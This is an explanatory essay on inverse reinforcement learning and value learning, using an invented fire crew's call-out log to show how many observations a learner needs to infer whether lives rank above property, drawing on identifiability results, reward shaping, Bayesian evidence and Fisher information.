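# How many observations a value learner needs to rank human priorities

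## Inferring what people put first from what they do

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from what they do. Engineers build them because people often act on priorities that they cannot write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off competing aims, but a machine can watch someone drive. Economists have studied nearly the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who work out what workers value from the job offers they accept, and health economists who estimate how physicians weigh risk against benefit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that used 110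 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

A value learner can observe a lot of behaviour and may still be unable to infer what people put first. A priority ordering ranks values by which one prevails when they conflict, so it affects behaviour only in those conflicts.

In an invented example, a value learner uses the logs of a fire crew's 1,000 call-outs to rank three values: lives, property and crew time. The crew puts lives first, property second and time last, but the learner is not given this ranking. In 970 call-outs, the same action is best under every ranking. These are ambiguous observations, meaning that several priority orderings explain the crew's action equally well. The other 30 are conflict cases, in which two values favour different actions. Property conflicts with time in 25 of them, and lives conflict with property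 in 5. The crew follows its true ranking in nine out of ten conflict cases.

### From a log to a reward function

To infer anything from the log, the learner needs a model of the crew's situation. A state is whatever matters at a given moment, such as how far the fire has spread, who is inside and how many engines have arrived. An action is what the crew does next, such as searching a floor or running out a hose. Rules give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. States, actions and rules together make up the environment.

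Adding a reward function gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The reward function assigns a numerical score to each state or action, and the learner assumes the crew pursues this score. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the crew got there. A policy specifies which action the crew takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A demonstration is a record of one call-out, from alarm to return, as a sequence of states and actions.

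Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is difficult because, as Kang points out, the data contain states and actions but no rewards. Many reward functions fit the same data, including one that assigns zero reward to everything (*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, 2026).

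Real crews do not behave optimally every time, so much later work uses a noisy choice model instead. It assumes that people choose better options more often but not always, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in reward. For two options A and B, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, give the formula as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B))))

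Here r is the reward and α measures consistency. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and when α is large they almost always choose the better option. If a choice has later consequences, the total reward the person can expect after taking that action replaces r.

The fire crew's nine-in-ten rate of picking the better option corresponds to α(r(A) − r(B)) = 2.2, since 1 / (1 + e^(−2.2)) is about 0.90. If the difference in reward doubles, the crew picks the better option about 99% of the time; if it halves, the rate drops to 75%. Using nine in ten for all 30 conflicts is therefore a simplification, because under this model the crew would choose less consistently when the difference in reward is smaller.

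The noise in people's choices can be interpreted in two ways. Economists usually attribute it to things the decision maker sees that are missing from the data. In the machine-learning interpretation, the person pursues reward plus a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice. Kang proves that the two interpretations give identical choice probabilities, so a log of states and actions can't be used to distinguish them. The difference still seems important for inferring priorities. For example, a crew that hosed a warehouse before searching it may have put property ahead of a life on that occasion, or it may have known from something not recorded in the log that nobody was inside.

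### What it means for a value to come first

"Lives come first" can mean at least three things, and they lead to different actions.

Machine learning usually treats a priority as a weight in a sum. The crew scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by that value's weight, and adds the results. The weights imply how much property the crew will give up to reduce the risk to a life by a given amount.

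Under a strict, or lexicographic, ordering, no gain on a lower value outweighs a loss on a higher one. If lives rank above property, property matters only between options that are exactly equal on lives, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match.

In the model of Hüyük and colleagues, the higher-ranked value determines the choice only when the options differ on it by more than a set threshold. Otherwise, the decision maker treats them as equal on that value and moves on to the next.

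Suppose a warehouse is on fire and a night watchman may be inside. The crew has three options, which all take the same time.

| Option | Risk that the watchman dies | Property saved |
|---|---|---|
| Search the whole building, then fight the fire | 1.0% | $100,000 |
| Search the ground floor, then fight the fire | 1.5% | $300,000 |
| Fight the fire at once | 4.0% | $900,000 |

A crew with a strict ordering searches the whole building, because that carries the lowest risk. A crew with a threshold of one percentage point searches the ground floor. It ignores the half-point difference in risk between the two searches and chooses the one that saves more property, but it rejects fighting the fire at once, which is 2.5 points riskier than the ground-floor search. A crew that weighs one percentage point of risk against $100,000 of property, or $10 million per life, fights the fire at once, because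 that saves $600,000 more than the ground-floor search and the extra risk counts for only $250,000.

The learner cannot infer the crew's priorities from one call-out. At $30 million per life, a weighted sum also favours the ground-floor search, and above $40 million it favours the full search. To distinguish a strict ordering from a very high dollar value per life, the learner would have to see what the crew does when much more property is at stake.

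Weights also make it less clear what putting a value "first" means. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who counts efficiency double and sustainability once. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability; a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the less efficient highway despite caring "twice as much" about efficiency. The weights also depend on the units. If time is measured in minutes instead of hours, the weight on time must be divided by sixty to describe the same driver. If the crew weighs its values, "lives before property" can only be a claim about conflicts of a certain size, and someone has to state that size before the learner can be right or wrong about it.

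Thresholds can also make preferences circular. Suppose a crew ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point, and has three options with risks of 1.0%, 1.6% and 2.2%, each saving more property than the one before. The crew prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but it prefers the first to the third because that difference in risk exceeds the threshold. No single reward function can represent this cycle. Hüyük and colleagues argue more generally that representing ordered priorities often requires several reward functions.

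*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) uses "threshold" differently, to mean a level beyond which more of a value no longer counts. If the crew regards any risk under 2% as safe enough, it picks the ground-floor search under this definition too. But if the options have risks of 10% and 10.5%, neither is safe enough, so the half-point difference decides the choice under this definition, while it is too small to count under the one-point threshold.

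Hüyük and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence that people reason lexicographically, while Tercan and Prabhu describe weighted sums as the most common way for designers to specify preferences in advance. Engineers have reason to like weighted sums because they keep the standard algorithms usable, but that isn't evidence that fire crews set priorities this way.

### Why most behaviour is ambiguous

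The 970 uninformative call-outs may look like a contrivance, but there are ordinary reasons to expect something like them.

Competent people avoid situations in which their priorities conflict. A good fire crew sends two engines so that one team can search while the other runs the hose. It also inspects warehouses beforehand and gets the owners to fit alarms, so that the watchman is out before anyone has to choose between saving him and saving the stock. Each of these precautions removes a choice that would have revealed the crew's ranking. A badly run crew would face more of these choices and leave a more informative log. The conflicts in a good crew's log probably come from bad days, when the second engine was in for repairs or two alarms came at once, so the learner sees the crew's priorities mostly under strain.

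Most actions also serve several values at once. Putting out a fire quickly protects the building and the people inside, and gets the crew home earlier. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues encountered this problem with simulated drivers on part of the Shanghai road network who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Roads that take longer to drive also tend to require more fuel, so quite different weights on sustainability and efficiency produced the same routes.

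Their other test was a simulated fire in a high-rise, with two less correlated values, following the rules and saving as many lives as possible even at great personal risk. There the algorithm recovered every pair of weights to within 0.002. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the trouble with the drivers to the correlation between values. That may not be the whole explanation, because the simulated firefighters chose with some randomness while the drivers always took the best route. How often someone picks the second-best option helps show how close the decision was, and the drivers' choices lacked this information.

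### Copying, recovering a reward and ranking

Many published results on sample size are not about priorities. A learner may have any of three goals, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving another.

Copying behaviour is the most modest aim. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for the fire crew might be people rescued, property saved and hours spent. If the learner finds a policy with the same expected total of each feature as the expert's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to find them. Abbeel and Ng noted that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy performs close to the expert's as measured by that function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents this as a practical way around the ambiguity of rewards. The method doesn't help anyone who wants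 the ranking, because it can match the expert's reward without determining the weights.

A learner can predict actions accurately and still get an important priority wrong. Suppose the crew always takes the best action when the rankings agree. A learner with the true ranking then predicts about 997 of the 1,000 actions correctly, while one whose only error is putting property above lives predicts about 993.

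The mistake would show up if conditions changed. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a copied policy is tied to the environment where the learner observed it, while a reward function can in principle carry over to a new one. If the fire station lost half its engines, conflicts would become common, and the old log would contain few examples to copy.

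Judging how well a learner has recovered a reward function requires a measure of error. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures imitation by how far the learner's distribution of whole trajectories diverges from the expert's, and reward recovery by the squared error in the reward's parameters. Its main results weight that squared error by how strongly each parameter affects the fit to the data. This is sensible statistics, but it is awkward for rare priorities. In the fire log, a large error in the exchange rate between lives and property would hardly change the fit, so it would add little to the weighted error. The weighted error can therefore be small even if the learner doesn't know whether lives come first.

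Ranking values is in one way easier than recovering the reward, because the learner needs only the order of the values and not the distances between them. One simulated driver in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' road network had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm copied the driver's routes exactly but learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. It gave sustainability some weight when the driver gave it none, but it put the three values in the correct order. The order was also correct for the other five drivers whose three weights all differed. This was not guaranteed, and the algorithm had the drivers' complete policies, not a sample of trips.

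A learner can also estimate the reward almost perfectly and still reverse the ranking. This happens if the true weights on two values are 0.51 and 0.49 and the learner estimates 0.49 and 0.51.

So the number of observations a learner needs depends on its goal. All 1,000 call-outs are useful for copying the fire crew. To estimate the exchange rate between lives and property, the learner needs conflicts between the two at a range of stakes. To find out only which comes first, it needs enough conflicts to distinguish the crew's priority from its lapses, and the log contains five conflicts.

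## What unlimited observation can and cannot settle

The fire log contains only five conflicts between lives and property. A longer log could settle how people rank the two only if the ranking is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation the learner observes, it cannot choose between them however long it watches.

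### Rewards that fit any log

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could work out the costs behind an optimal control policy. They credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with pointing out the same problem for rewards. Like the all-zero reward, any reward function that gives the same score to every action in every state fits any log, because it makes every action optimal. If the crew always acts the same way in the same state, a reward function that scores the crew's action one and every other action zero also fits.

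In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes constant rewards. It also includes every positive multiple of any reward in it, because scaling all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best.

Under the noisy choice model, doubling either the scores or the consistency α makes the crew lapse less often, so the learner can recover the scale of the scores only if it already knows α. This hardly matters for a ranking, because multiplying the weights on lives, property and time by the same positive number does not change their order.

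### Moving reward from one step to another

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a less obvious change that never affects the best policy. It is now known as potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

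Here a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below one by which the person multiplies rewards for each step they are delayed.

Suppose a fire in an empty barn can be burning, contained or over. While it is burning, the crew can contain it and then put it out, or withdraw and let the barn burn down. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 4 for burning, −20 for contained and 0 for over.

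| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the fire (burning to contained) | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × (−20) − 4 = −23 |
| Put it out (contained to over) | 10 | 10 + 0 + 20 = 30 |
| Withdraw (burning to over) | 5.8 | 5.8 + 0 − 4 = 1.8 |

With the original reward, containing the fire and putting it out is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and withdrawing is worth 5.8. With the shaped reward, containing it is worth −23 + 0.9 × 30 = 4, and withdrawing is worth 1.8. Both totals fall by 4, the potential of the starting state, so the gap is still 2.2. If α is 1, the crew contains the fire nine times in ten under either reward.

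This works for any potentials and any number of steps. The potential of each state along the way is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next, and discounting makes the two cancel. The remaining term depends only on where the crew started, so it is the same for every plan. The individual scores can still change so much that a reader of the shaped column would think this crew hates containing fires and loves mopping up.

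Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that shaping and rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best behavior when nothing is known about the environment. In a single known environment with a crew that never lapses, other changes can also leave the crew's choice the same. For example, the crew would still contain the fire if the score for withdrawing from the barn were anything below 8.

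### What one environment reveals

Lapses remove that slack, because their frequency shows how large the gap between two options is. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much ambiguity is left. They assume that the learner knows the environment, the discount factor and the crew's consistency, and has watched for so long that it knows the exact probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, they proved, exactly one reward function produces this policy and makes v(s) the total value of being in state s:

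f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ is 1/α, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The first term comes from the data. The other two are potential shaping, with −v as the potential, and v can be any function of the state. Observing one environment therefore determines the reward only up to potential shaping.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and four actions, the reward function has 400 scores. The four action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies three independent numbers per state, or 300 in all. That leaves one unknown per state.

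Setting v to zero everywhere gives a third reward for the barn: about −0.1 for containing the fire, −2.3 for withdrawing and 0 for putting it out. A crew with this reward cares only about the present step, and its log would be identical to that of a crew that plans ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume this kind of short-sightedness.

Economists had the result first. Kang attributes it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. They also proposed a remedy, which is to fix the score of one action in every state beforehand. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, and the economist sets its cost by hand. The data then determine all the other scores. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, since it rules out no preferences. That seems right as long as conditions stay the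 same. But if the assumed score is wrong, the learner ends up with a shaped version of the true reward, which can give bad predictions in a new environment.

### Why a second environment helps

How much shaping adds to a step depends on the discount factor and on where each action leads. Shaping that does not change behaviour in one environment will therefore usually change it in another.

Suppose a second crew has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original reward, containing the fire is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and withdrawing is worth 5.8, so this crew contains about 14% of barn fires. Under the shaped reward, containing is worth −8 and withdrawing 1.8, so it would contain about one in 18,000. The two rewards were indistinguishable in the first crew's log, but a few dozen of the second crew's call-outs would probably tell them apart.

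Cao and colleagues proved the general version. If two people share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. This constant is added to the reward at every step, including the steps after the fire is out, and never affects a choice. Two policies are enough because the formula for f must give the same reward in both environments, which yields one equation for each pair of state and action but only two unknowns for each state. If the equations have no solution, the two people do not share a reward, so the learner can sometimes detect that its assumption is false.

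An experimenter who could choose the environments might do better, but two that differ by accident can be enough. A single crew can provide both environments if its circumstances change while its priorities stay the same, as might happen when a station loses half its engines.

### Several experts, and things that nobody controls

The condition for "sufficiently different" is hard to check in the form Cao and colleagues gave. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation. They put the equations into one matrix, built from the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments, and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 random trials with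 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. A larger matrix of the same kind handles three or more experts.

The barn fails this test if the two crews differ only in their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues showed that, in that case, the actions must lead to different next states from enough of the states, and in the barn the crew's choice affects what happens next only while the fire is burning. The two crews' choices reveal that containing the fire scores 6.8 less than withdrawing, and that putting out a contained fire scores 10 more than a step after everything is over. They don't reveal how bad it is for the barn to be burning at all, because nothing a crew does affects whether it faces a burning barn.

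Weather raises the same difficulty. Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of experts can determine the reward up to a constant. They tested this on a grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushed the agent around. Adding experts who faced different winds reduced the ambiguity, but only up to the fourth expert. Yet the recovered reward produced the right policy under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced. I expect this ambiguity to be mostly harmless for rankings because, although a crew may well enjoy dry weather, its actions don't affect the weather.

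Whether a learned reward carries over to new conditions depends on how much the conditions change. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward learned in two environments gives optimal behaviour in a particular third exactly when watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered the stronger requirement that a reward work after any small change in the transition probabilities and any change in the safety constraints. To meet it, the learner must know the reward up to a constant.

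All of these theorems assume finitely many states and actions. In their 2026 work on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the single-environment result to general spaces for tasks with a fixed number of steps. These spaces can include continuous quantities such as temperature or water pressure. The reward is again identifiable only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in situations that occur with probability zero.

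The results also depend on the randomness in the person's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) gave an example with a different model of randomness, in which the person never takes the worse of two actions, so that action's score could be far lower without changing behaviour. Rolland and colleagues write that their results hold for a broad class of such models, but the example suggests that this requires every action to have some chance of being chosen. More generally, the learner has to know how lapses arise, or it can't tell a preference from a mistake.

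Rules cause a similar loss. In another example from the 2023 paper, a person is allowed to take an action at most three-quarters of the time and takes it exactly that often. The person would behave the same way even if the action's score were much higher. A fire crew is in this position if its regulations require a full search before any hose work. Its log would look the same whether it put lives first or only followed the regulations.

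### Comparing kinds of evidence

A learner can learn about a reward from demonstrations, or by showing a fire chief two recorded call-outs and asking which went better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares such sources by grouping together rewards that would produce identical data, even if the data were unlimited. One source is more informative than another if it splits the rewards into finer groups. A source is good enough for a purpose if all the rewards within each group serve that purpose equally well.

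| Unlimited data | Changes in reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Changes to steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to steps that the person can never reach |
| Demonstrations with noisy choice | All shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while its average stays the same; changes to steps that the person can never reach |
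| Demonstrations of optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |

The data in each row leave open every question that the data in the row above leave open, and more, so in principle comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. The top row is a little unrealistic because it includes comparisons between a single step and nothing. A fire chief would struggle to say whether one minute of hosing, with no before or after, is better than nothing.

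Noise makes comparisons more informative, as it does demonstrations. A chief who never made mistakes would reveal only which of two call-outs was better. If the chief errs more often when the two are close in value, the error rate also reveals how much better. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to know every error rate precisely.

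The third row matters when conditions change. Suppose hosing a burning warehouse saves it 80% of the time. Demonstrations then reveal the average score for hosing but not the separate scores for success and failure. If better pumps raise the success rate to 95%, the learner can't work out the new average. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards can depend on outcomes, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can imply any scores at all for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed.

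They also proved that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither is more informative than the other. In a single environment, however, most sources leave much the same ambiguity.

### Two rewards for one fire crew

To apply this to the fire crew's ranking, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum and that "first" refers to conflicts between one percentage point of risk to a life and $100,000 of property. Here are two candidates, with α set to 1:

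| Score for | Lives-first reward | Property-first reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of a death by one percentage point | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Saving $100,000 of property | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Saving one hour of crew time | 2.2 | 3.8 |

The first reward values a life at $15 million, and the second at about $8.3 million.

Suppose the choice in each of the 970 routine call-outs is between attacking the fire at once and waiting for a second engine. Attacking at once lowers the risk of a death by one point, saves $100,000 and takes the same time. It is better by 6.6 + 4.4 = 11 under the lives-first reward and by 5.0 + 6.0 = 11 under the property-first reward. The probability of choosing to attack at once is therefore the same under both rewards, about 99.998%.

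A learner updates its beliefs by comparing how probable each candidate reward made the crew's action. Here both rewards make the action equally probable, whether the crew attacks or waits, so the learner's odds don't change. If it began with even odds between the two rewards, it still has even odds after 970 routine call-outs, and would after 970 million.

The 25 conflicts between property and time don't help either. If an extra hour of hosing saves $100,000, staying scores 2.2 higher than leaving under both rewards, so both predict that the crew stays 90% of the time. Only the five conflicts between lives and property distinguish the two rewards. The lives-first reward predicts that the crew protects the person 90% of the time, and the property-first reward predicts 27%.

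An unlimited log from this crew would eventually settle the matter, because it would keep adding five such conflicts per thousand call-outs. It would not help if the crew were so well organised that it never faced such a conflict. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, those conflicts would then be steps that the crew can never reach, so the reward for them could be anything.

The example depends on the routine call-outs all being alike. Suppose that in some of them, attacking at once lowers the risk of a death by two points and still saves $100,000. Attacking at once is then better by 17.6 under the lives-first reward and by 16 under the property-first one. We would expect the crew to wait by mistake once in 44 million such call-outs under the first reward and once in 9 million under the second. As long as the crew sometimes makes mistakes, this difference identifies the ranking even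 if lives and property never conflict, although no fire service will ever attend enough fires to measure it.

### When the ranking is identifiable and the reward is not

Shaping alone does not hide a ranking of whole call-outs. It changes the total reward of every plan that starts from the same state by the same amount, so a crew that prefers saving the watchman to saving the stock still does so under every shaped reward. But shaping can change a ranking based on the scores for single steps, as in the barn example.

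A list of what the crew cares about can rule out shaping altogether. In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that one environment determines the reward exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of those features amounts to shaping or, where there are safety constraints, to a mix of shaping and the constraint costs. Rolland and colleagues saw the benefit in a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states. With an unrestricted reward, two environments gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same two environments determined all three weights. This result depends heavily on that assumption. If the fire crew also cares about its own safety and the list leaves that out, the learner will get exact weights for an incomplete list.

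The order of the weights may be identifiable even when the weights themselves are not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper gives a way to check. They proved that, for weighted sums, the undetectable changes in the weights are the same whatever the true weights are. Someone who knows which situations arise can therefore work out these changes before seeing any choices. If the weights are unrestricted, the order of two values is identifiable exactly when every undetectable change moves both their weights by the same amount.

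Without the fire crew's five conflicts between lives and property, a learner cannot detect a change that lowers the weight on lives and raises the weights on property and time by the same amount. A shift of 1.6 turns the lives-first reward above into the property-first one, so the ranking is not identifiable.

If the log contains only conflicts between one point of risk and $100,000, or between $100,000 and one hour, the undetectable change is to raise or lower all three weights by the same amount. Adding 10 to each weight in the lives-first reward cuts the implied value of a life from $15 million to about $11.5 million but doesn't change the crew's choices. The learner can therefore find the order of the weights from this log, but not the exchange rate.

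If the stakes are limited, even an unlimited log may not distinguish a strict ordering from a very high value per life. Suppose the log never includes more than $50 million of property or a difference in risk smaller than a tenth of a percentage point. A crew that always takes its best option and values a life at more than $50 billion then makes the same choices as a crew that would never trade a life for property.

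## How much an ambiguous observation tells the learner

With an unlimited log of call-outs, the learner would eventually work out whether the fire crew puts lives above property. Real logs are finite, and how soon the learner can work this out depends on how much each call-out shifts its beliefs.

### The evidence in one call-out

Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities to two rankings. Both put crew time last, but one puts lives above property and the other puts property above lives. When the learner sees an action, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds between them:

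new odds = old odds × P(action if lives come first) / P(action if property comes first)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. The learner's earlier beliefs affect it only through the old odds.

| Call-out | Action | Probability if lives come first | Probability if property comes first | Likelihood ratio |
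|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Attack at once | 99.998% | 99.998% | 1 |
| Routine | Wait | 0.002% | 0.002% | 1 |
| Property against time | Stay and save property | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Property against time | Leave early | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Lives against property | Protect the person | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Lives against property | Protect the property | 10% | 90% | 1/9 |

Only the last two rows change the odds. The likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so the 970 routine call-outs, each with a ratio of 1, have a combined ratio of 1. The 25 conflicts between property and time also have a combined ratio of 1 here, but each would have a ratio of nine to one if the learner were comparing rankings that disagreed about property and time.

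Independence matters more for the five conflicts between lives and property. If all five happened on one night under one exhausted commander, the crew's choices could share a cause, such as a wrong report that a building was empty. The learner would then learn less from them than from five independent conflicts.

In practice, the ratio for a routine call-out may be close to 1 but not exactly 1. Suppose a lives-first crew takes the best action in 99.9% of routine call-outs and a property-first crew in 99.8%. If the crew puts lives first, 970 such call-outs typically move even odds to about 1.35 to 1. Matching the average evidence from one conflict would take more than 5,000 of them. This evidence depends on a difference of one lapse per thousand call-outs, so a slightly wrong assumption about how often crews lapse could cancel or reverse it.

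### From one conflict to a firm answer

Conflicts between lives and property make up 0.5% of call-outs. If each call-out has this chance of being one, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in N call-outs is 0.995^N. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6

The learner therefore needs 598 call-outs. A handy approximation is three divided by the conflict rate, which gives 600.

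Suppose the learner starts from even odds and must reach 99 to 1 before it settles on a ranking. The odds then depend on the lead, which is the number of conflicts in which the crew protected the person minus the number in which it protected the property. A lead of one gives odds of 9 to 1, a lead of two gives 81 to 1, and a lead of three gives 729 to 1, so the learner stops when either side leads by three.

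If the crew really puts lives first, each conflict raises the lead by one with probability 0.9 and lowers it by one with probability 0.1, an average gain of 0.8. The lead reaches plus three before minus three with probability 729/730, so the average lead at the end is 3 × 728/730 = 2.99. Dividing by the average gain gives the average number of conflicts:

2.99 / 0.8 = 3.74

At one conflict per 200 call-outs, that is about 750 call-outs.

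Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that a test that stops at fixed odds needs the fewest observations on average of any test between two hypotheses with error rates at least as low. A learner with these two candidates and these error rates therefore needs at least 750 observations on average, however cleverly it analyses the log.

Results vary widely around the average. For a 95% chance of reaching 99 to 1, the learner needs roughly 1,700 call-outs, because conflicts may take a while to occur and the crew may go against its ranking in one of them. With the five conflicts in the log, there is a 92% chance that the crew followed its ranking at least four times, which gives odds of at least 729 to 1. There is a 7% chance that it did so only three times, in which case the odds are 9 to 1 and the learner would have to keep watching.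 In the remaining 1% of cases, the evidence favors the wrong ranking.

The table varies the conflict rate and the crew's reliability, which is how often the crew follows its true ranking in a conflict. The last four columns give the average number of call-outs needed to reach 99 to 1.

| Conflict rate | Call-outs for a 95% chance of one conflict | 60% reliable | 75% reliable | 90% reliable | 99% reliable |
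|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 198 | 75 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 11,800 | 1,980 | 750 | 200 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 118,000 | 19,800 | 7,500 | 2,000 |

If conflicts are ten times rarer, the wait is ten times longer in every column. Reliability has a less regular effect. The learner can identify the ranking from one conflict if the crew follows it 99% of the time, but if the crew follows it only 60% of the time, the learner needs a lead of 12, which takes about 59 conflicts.

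The number of conflicts the learner must observe rises steeply as the crew's choices approach a coin toss. At 55% reliability the learner needs a lead of 23, which takes about 225 conflicts on average. That is nearly four times as many as at 60% reliability, where the crew's edge over a coin toss is twice as large.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derived the general rule. If the two hypotheses are mirror images, with a reward difference of g in one direction or the other, the average evidence per choice is

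αg × tanh(αg / 2)

Here α is the person's consistency, and the unit is the natural logarithm of the odds. For the 90% crew, αg is ln 9, or 2.2, and the second factor is 0.8, so each conflict adds about 1.76. When αg is small, the formula gives close to half the square of αg, so halving the edge quadruples the number of choices needed. Xing also proved a lower limit on the number of choices that any test with a fixed sample needs. At 55% reliability, such a test needs at least 96 conflicts to keep the chance of error to 1% under both rankings.

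All these figures assume that the learner knows how reliable the crew is. Under that assumption, three conflicts that all favour lives give the same odds as 103 conflicts split 53 to 50, because lives lead by three in both. But the second record is good reason to doubt that this crew follows its ranking nine times in ten.

The figures also assume that the rival ranking is an exact mirror image. Under the less decisive property-first reward in the last section, the crew would protect the person 27% of the time, not 10%. Seeing the crew protect the person then multiplies the odds by 3.3 instead of 9, and the average evidence per conflict falls from 1.76 to 0.89. The learner therefore needs more conflicts to rule out a slight preference for property than a strong one.

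### Information in a noisy choice

Using two named rankings simplifies the arithmetic, but a crew that weighs its values could have any weights. Fisher information measures how precisely the learner can estimate those weights from each choice, and the estimate becomes more precise as the total information across choices grows.

Let p be the probability that the crew chooses the first of two options, and let t be the quantity the learner wants to estimate. Suppose that raising t by one unit raises the first option's advantage in reward by D. Under the noisy choice model, a small change in t changes p at a rate of αp(1 − p)D. The outcome is a yes or a no, and its variance is p(1 − p). Fisher information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

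information = α² × p(1 − p) × D²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the crew is equally likely to choose either option. It falls to 0.09 when the probability of choosing one of them is 90%, and to about 0.01 when it is 99%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the same factor to set how much a comparison should change a reward model. The change is largest when the options have equal reward and approaches zero when one is far better.

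For the fire crew, t is the shift that separates the two rewards in the last section. Raising t by one adds one to the weight on lives and subtracts one from the weights on property and time. With lives-first weights of 6.6, 4.4 and 2.2, and α = 1, four kinds of call-out give the following information about t.

| What the better option achieves | p(1 − p) | D² | Information about t |
|---|---|---|---|
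| Saves $100,000 but costs an hour | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts risk by one point and saves $100,000 | 0.000017 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts risk by two points and saves $100,000 | 0.000000023 | 1 | 0.000000023 |
| Cuts risk by one point but loses $100,000 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 |

An observation can fail to inform the learner about t in two ways, and the first row shows one of them. The crew hesitates between the two options, so its choices are informative about something. But they can't reveal t because, as in the last section, changing t shifts the weights on property and time equally.

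In the third row the options do differ in the relevant respect, but one is better on both lives and property, so the crew almost always chooses it, whatever the exact weights. It would take about 16 million such call-outs to give the learner as much information as one in which lives and property conflict. The second row has both problems.

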